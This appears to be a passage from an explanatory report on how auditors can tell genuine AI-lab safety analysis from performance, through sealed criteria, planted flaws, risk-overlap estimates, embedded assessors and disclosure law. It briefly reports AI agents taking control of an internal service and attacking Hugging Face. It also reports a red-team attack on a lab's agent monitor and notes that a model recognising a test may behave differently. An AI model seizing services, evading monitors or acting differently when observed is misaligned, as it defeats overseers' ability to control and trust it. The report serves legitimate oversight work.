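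Independent investigators have not yet determined how well OpenAI handled its warnings. METR's visit covered the agents' behaviour, but not the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants deeper inquiries that would also examine whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

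OpenAI wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. This is a reasonable defence for the alert on 27 June, because staff could not know what the agents would do two weeks later. It is a poor defence of the decision to resume testing on 7 July, because responders knew by then that agents had taken control of an internal service and could have foreseen that the agents might try again.

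## How an auditor could tell real analysis from performance

In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced an alert, took a compromised service offline and fixed its weaknesses, but the hacking tests still went ahead. An outsider counting these activities would have thought the company was being careful. Researchers have found the same pattern in older industries, where people can do a lot of safety work without learning whether anything is safe. Their explanations suggest what an auditor of an AI lab should check.

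### Work that reassures without informing

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander coined the term "probative blindness" for cases where an activity raises people's confidence in safety more than the knowledge it provides can justify.

An activity provides knowledge only if a dangerous product would probably have produced a different result. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous, and that safe products pass a review 99% of the time. If dangerous products pass 98% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to 9.9%. If dangerous products pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 2%, but the committee holds the same certificate in both cases. In an extreme case, staff at the Nimrod's independent adviser approved the manufacturer's reports without reading them, so they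 would have approved a bad analysis as readily as a good one.

Organisations have reasons to keep doing safety work even when it doesn't remove hazards. In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Rae and David Provan distinguish activities done for the sake of safety from whether anyone gets hurt. They describe four kinds of safety work. Social safety shows employees that the organisation cares, demonstrated safety satisfies regulators and customers, administrative safety produces and follows rules, and physical safety changes the workplace. Only physical safety removes hazards directly, so an organisation can do a lot of the other three while the hazards remain.

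Rae later tested one such activity with Jop Havinga and Mohammed Ibrahim Shire. Many construction companies require workers to fill in a short risk assessment card, often called a "Take 5", before each task. For *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022), the researchers observed and interviewed workers on a large building project during periods when the cards were compulsory, optional and banned. They found no evidence that the cards helped people plan their work, pay more attention or learn about hazards. Workers who defended the cards tended to think the cards helped somebody else. The cards left a paper trail that could deflect blame after an accident. The trial covered far too few working hours to show whether accidents became more or less common, but it looked for each way in which the cards might prevent one.

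Auditors can make the problem worse. In *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors can't examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its system for checking itself. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to inspect. A quality management certificate, for example, shows that a factory follows its documented procedures, but the factory can do that and still make a poor product. Audits of British railway safety cases had the same weakness.

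Plans can also serve as symbols. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls some disaster plans "fantasy documents". When an organisation has no experience of a disaster, its planners treat it as a bigger version of something familiar. The oil industry had cleaned up small spills in calm water, so its plan for Alaska's Prince William Sound assumed that it could handle a huge one in much the same way. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, equipment that should have arrived within five hours took more than twelve, because the barge that carried it was out of service. Planners can produce such a plan without lying, since they may believe it, and regulators who want the tankers to sail have little reason to object.

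It is therefore more useful for an auditor to ask whether the analysis could have produced bad news, and whether bad news would have changed anything, than to spend much effort on whether a lab's staff are sincere. The Nimrod's analysts and the Alaskan planners may all have been sincere. Five tests can help answer the first two questions.

### Sealed criteria and a log of changes

The simplest test is whether the failure criterion existed before the results did. Larkfield's lawyer keeps a dated copy of the criterion for overnight jobs, but an outsider would have to trust the lawyer. A hash function removes that need by turning a file into a short string of characters that nobody can, in practice, reproduce with a different file. Larkfield publishes the string before testing begins and the file after the launch, and anyone can then check that the two match. The criterion stays secret until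 the file is published, which keeps it from leaking into Joist's training data before then.

A dishonest lab could seal 20 versions of its failure criterion with different thresholds and reveal whichever one its model passed. To prevent this, the auditor should number every sealed file and insist on seeing them all. A lab could also run the test privately and write the criterion afterwards, so the auditor needs the records of computer use that would show an earlier run. A criterion that was always going to be easy to pass is harder to catch. One way is to apply it to a model already known to be bad and see whether that model fails. OpenAI's user trial would have failed this check, because the flattering GPT-4o update passed the trial.

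The log of changes records later changes to the criteria, which matters because medical researchers often switched outcomes without saying so. OpenAI commits in its governance framework to publish material updates, with reasons, within 30 days. But the company decides which updates are material, and an important deletion can be easy to miss in a long list of small edits. An auditor should therefore compare the old and new texts line by line before reading the company's summary, then check which differences the summary left out.

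### Planted flaws

An auditor can test how well reviewers read a safety case by hiding mistakes in it. Programmers have used this technique, called error seeding, since the 1970s. Suppose the auditor plants ten flaws in a copy of Larkfield's case for Joist, such as a backup log from an older version of the product. The reviewers catch six of them and also find nine real flaws. If they find real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, those nine are 60% of the total, so the document has about 15 real flaws and the reviewers missed about six.

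Expert reviewers can do badly on this test. In a study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1998, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn put eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to several hundred of a journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses, and about one in six noticed none. A release committee would learn almost nothing from the signature of a reviewer like that.

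The same idea applies to safeguards. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes this as the first assessment of a frontier developer's live internal systems by an outsider working inside the company. Attacking a live monitor shows what it misses, which an auditor cannot learn from a document describing what its designers meant it to catch.

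A lab could game the test by warning the reviewers or planting obvious errors. Even an honest auditor will tend to plant flaws that are easier to find than the real ones, because a person who invents a mistake already understands it. That makes the estimate of six remaining flaws too low. The auditor could do better by planting a real mistake that went unnoticed in one of the lab's earlier safety cases. Somebody also has to remove every planted flaw before the committee reads the document.

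### Predictions and later failures

An auditor can ask a lab to record which of its predicted problems later occurred, which was not done at Savannah River. For example, before launch, Larkfield lists ways its model Joist might fail and gives each a probability. Six months later, someone who has not seen the list writes down what went wrong, and the auditor compares the two.

Two useful measures are the share of serious failures the list named and how closely its probabilities matched what happened. If Joist had eight serious failures and the list had named five of them, Larkfield foresaw 63%. If the list also gave ten failures a 20% chance each, about two of them should have happened. If seven did, the committee was far too confident that they wouldn't.

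The easiest way to cheat is to write vague entries. "Joist behaves unexpectedly" will match nearly any failure, so each entry needs to specify what Joist would do, to what, and under which conditions. A very long list also raises the share of failures foreseen, but the probabilities assigned to the entries limit how much padding can help, because 200 entries at 20% each imply 40 expected failures.

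Good analysis can also do badly on this test. If Larkfield predicts that Joist will delete backups and then moves them where Joist can't reach them, the failure never happens and the prediction seems wrong. The committee should forecast what would happen if it launched the product unchanged, and mark each failure that it later acted to prevent. The auditor can then set those entries aside, or run the old version on copied data to see whether it fails as predicted.

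### Decisions that changed

The most direct evidence that an analysis matters is that it changed the decision. To show this, the lab has to write down its intended decision before the analysis starts. Larkfield might write "launch to all 2,000 customers in three weeks, with overnight jobs". If the committee settles on "launch to 20 customers, with separate backups", the auditor can ask which finding led to each change and who agreed to it.

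A lab that knows about the test could start with an exaggerated plan. Larkfield could announce a launch to 5,000 customers, then cut it to the 2,000 it had always intended and take credit for caution. Sales contracts, budgets and staff schedules from the same weeks would reveal the real plan. A lab could also record dozens of trivial changes, so the auditor should look for ones that required a sacrifice, such as a delay or the loss of a feature that someone had wanted to keep.

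If an auditor looks at only a few releases, finding that none were changed is weak evidence that the analysis is a sham. If one release in ten deserves a change, an honest committee would leave five releases in a row unchanged 59% of the time, and 20 in a row 12% of the time. The chance would fall below 5% only after 29 releases. Frontier labs update their models often enough for an auditor to collect such a series within a few years, especially if it includes decisions about internal deployment.

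### Estimating what everybody missed

None of these tests shows how many risks are missing from the list. An auditor can estimate this by having two teams analyse a product separately and checking how many risks both teams found. Ecologists use a similar method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many fish in a second catch carry marks.

Suppose team A finds 20 risks with Joist and team B finds 25, and 10 risks appear on both lists. Team B found 10 of team A's 20, or half. If it found half of all the risks there are, its 25 must be half of the total, which makes the total 50. In symbols, with *a* and *b* for the two lists and *m* for the matches:

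*N* = *a* × *b* / *m* = 20 × 25 / 10 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 different risks, so about 15 of the estimated 50 are missing. Potts and colleagues used the same reasoning for the warfarin service. The estimate is rough even when the assumptions hold, because with lists this short, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 35 to 63 risks. Matching the risks also takes judgement. If the auditor decides that two of the ten matches describe different problems, the estimate rises from 50 to about 63.

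The important assumption is that a risk found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. In practice it usually is more likely. Both teams at Larkfield notice the obvious risks and overlook what no engineer at the company has ever seen. Suppose there are another 50 risks that only someone who has worked a customer's night shift would recognise, and neither team has such a person. The true total is then 100, but the lists don't change, so the formula still gives 50. The auditor would report 15 missing risks when there are 65.

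Risks that are just harder to find have a similar effect. If there are 20 easy risks that each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 60 hard ones that each team has a 10% chance of finding, each team would find about 22, and the two teams would have about 13 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 36, less than half of the real 80. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. But it can be too high if the teams divide the work between them, because they will then find few of the same risks regardless of how many exist.

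The overlap is also easy to manipulate. If the teams compare notes before handing in their lists and the matches rise from 10 to 18, the formula estimates a total of about 28 risks. The teams have found 27, so their lists look almost complete, even though they contain fewer different risks than before. An auditor should pick the teams, keep them apart and make them differ as much as possible. A customer's system administrator and an engineer from another company would share fewer blind spots with Larkfield's staff than a second team from Larkfield would.

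### Candour and records

All these tests need written records, which may stop people from speaking openly. Jim Miller and Todd Rosenblum, two former US defence officials, describe this problem in a 2017 Atlantic Council paper. Between 2002 and 2007, Miller led an outside team that reviewed military concepts and strategies. Miller and Rosenblum recall that premortems taught the team something new in each of about two dozen reviews. But they worried that opponents inside the government would use the results to attack a plan, that the results would leak to the press or Congress, and that participants would water the plan down in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

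An AI lab has the same fears, and also fears that its own written warnings could be used against it in a lawsuit. If Joist destroys a customer's database, the customer's lawyers can demand Larkfield's internal documents. A note that reads "Joist will wipe someone's database overnight" would help them show that the company knew of the danger. Some of the organisations that Martelaro and colleagues heard about avoided looking for hazards for this reason.

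Keeping no record does not remove the legal risk. Lawyers can question the meeting's attendees under oath, and a company without records will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. The most damaging document is one that names a danger and shows no response, which a lab can avoid by responding. Without a record, Larkfield's product manager may also forget an item, or leave before anyone acts on it, and the next team will have to discover it again.

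It is unclear how much keeping records reduces candour. Miller and Rosenblum describe their own experience without a comparison. Staff at Savannah River named many risks in premortems that the site recorded, so recording doesn't silence everyone, though it may have silenced the people with the most embarrassing risks to report.

Other industries have tried several remedies:

- **Legal privilege.** A lab can have its lawyers run the exercise, since courts usually protect communications made to obtain legal advice. The protection does not extend to the underlying facts, and a company that shows the document to an outside auditor may lose it. Privilege therefore works against auditing.
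- **Protection by statute.** Under an American law of 2005, hospitals can give analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations, and people who sue generally can't use those analyses in court. Patients' medical records remain available, so the law protects the hospital's discussion of a mistake without hiding the mistake.
- **Confidential reporting.** NASA has collected pilots' reports of errors since 1976 and removes the names. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

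Neither the hospital law nor NASA's scheme covers AI labs. A law like the one for hospitals would be the most useful of the three for a frontier lab, as long as an auditor could still read everything. But it might leave victims of an accident unable to prove what the company knew.

Even without a new law, a lab can separate what people said from who said it. Larkfield could hold its premortem without a recording and let people hand in unsigned notes. The committee would then keep a list of the possible failures people raised, its response to each and its reasons, and deposit a sealed copy with an auditor. This protects an engineer from an angry manager, but it doesn't protect Larkfield from a court. In a team of six, colleagues may also guess who wrote "we let Joist delete backups". If the committee drops an item, the auditor should at least be able to see that.

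### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An auditor needs access to the lab to run these tests, and until recently outsiders had little. Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked almost entirely from published documents. Most other outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing that late could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

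When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text that METR published. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the evaluator had no other criticisms or had some that weren't approved.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised something better. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published seven principles for such work ten days later, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but for a finding about a model that is about to launch, it could last until after the launch.

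On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
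| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, no payment |
| Goodfire | The inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, publishes some findings |

The terms are a clear improvement on June's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but Transluce may tell readers if a removal affected its conclusions. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused, and the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report. Transluce will see safety case documents, so it could check some of them against the tests they cite.

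Other terms would make an auditor's work harder. OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which are the models the public knows least about. If Apollo learns something from a conversation with an OpenAI employee, OpenAI must confirm it before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

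NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports more criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself does not consider its access comparable to an employee's.

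Internal chat messages can help an auditor tell real analysis from performance. A safety case records what its writers were willing to defend, while messages from the same week may show that they had already chosen a launch date. For the same reason, an employee who approaches the auditor privately is a better source than one management has put forward.

A dispute began within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't settle who is right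 without seeing the agreement. But the public knows about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Under the terms METR had in June, the dispute might have stayed private.

That right also has limits. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list much of what was missing, so readers know how much they must take on trust.

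OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of those announced examines how the company decides whether to release a model. An assessor may therefore find that a test was poor without learning whether a good one would have changed the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on actual decisions. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a published reply from the developer to each set of recommendations. The replies would give an auditor a record of which findings the lab acted on.

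### The three dismissals

Embedded assessors also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three published their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI answered the next day that they had committed a "significant breach of trust". The company added that it had investigated first and had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

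In their letter, Korbak and colleagues answer specific accusations. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, when OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work, and says he followed the rules in place at the time. Mikita Balesni was negotiating with other companies about keeping models easy to monitor, and writes that board members and senior executives knew. Jasmine Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting and asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

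The public can't check either account, and both could be partly true. Either way, an employee who believes Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will probably give an assessor only safe answers. The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside experts. The last request would be easy to grant. Written rules would also protect OpenAI, because it could then cite the exact rule an employee had broken.

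### What the law requires

Laws could give auditors what companies are reluctant to offer, but the current ones mostly require publication.

| Rule | Main requirements for the largest developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, review it yearly, explain material changes within 30 days, publish risk assessments with new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | None required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
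| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | A new state office oversees developers |
| The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Send regulators a report on each model that justifies why its risks are acceptable | Independent evaluators must test the model, with some exceptions |
| Illinois' SB 315 (2026) | Publish a safety framework | A yearly independent audit of compliance |

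These rules support some of the five tests. California's 30-day rule creates a log of changes. The state also requires a developer that removes confidential passages from its published documents to describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can compare the two versions after an accident. The European code comes closest to requiring a safety case, because the developer has to explain its reasoning and name conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

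No rule in the table requires planted flaws, a comparison of predictions with later failures, or a record of decisions that an analysis changed. Illinois goes furthest on audits, but its auditors check only whether a developer complied with the law. A developer could publish a weak framework, follow it faithfully and pass, as Power's work would predict. The rules also leave developers much discretion. In the governance framework it wrote to satisfy California and the EU, OpenAI says that it reviews the framework every year and considers every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, but only that it "may" consult outside experts.

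California also prohibits retaliation against employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger. The protection covers reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them. It doesn't cover conversations with outside research organisations, such as the one OpenAI's dismissed researchers were accused of handling badly.

### AI models as reviewers

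Outside experts are scarce and slow, so AI models are a tempting substitute. Anthropic has already published a model's review of one of its risk reports.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge safety research by asking them to pick, from each of 92 pairs of research proposals, the one that experts had rated higher. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for a human expert. Random guessing would average 50% and would reach 60% or more about 4% of the time. Since this was the best of several models, luck could explain much of its lead over guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored close to chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

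Finding a flaw in a safety case is different from picking the better of two research proposals, where there is no correct answer yet and even the human experts often disagreed. Many flaws in a safety case are matters of fact, such as a log from the wrong version or a claim contradicted by an internal message. A model that reads everything may be very good at finding those, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

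A lab also can't make up for a model's weak judgement by asking many copies of it. If three reviewers were each right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 65% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Their lists of risks would also overlap so much that an estimate of missing risks based on that overlap would be far too low.

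Testing a reviewer with planted flaws is more practical when the reviewer is a model rather than a person, because a model needs no rest or fee. An auditor could hide flaws in 200 old safety cases, measure how many of each kind the model finds, and use it to search only for the kinds it finds reliably. The auditor would have to disguise the test well, since a model that recognises it may read more carefully than usual.
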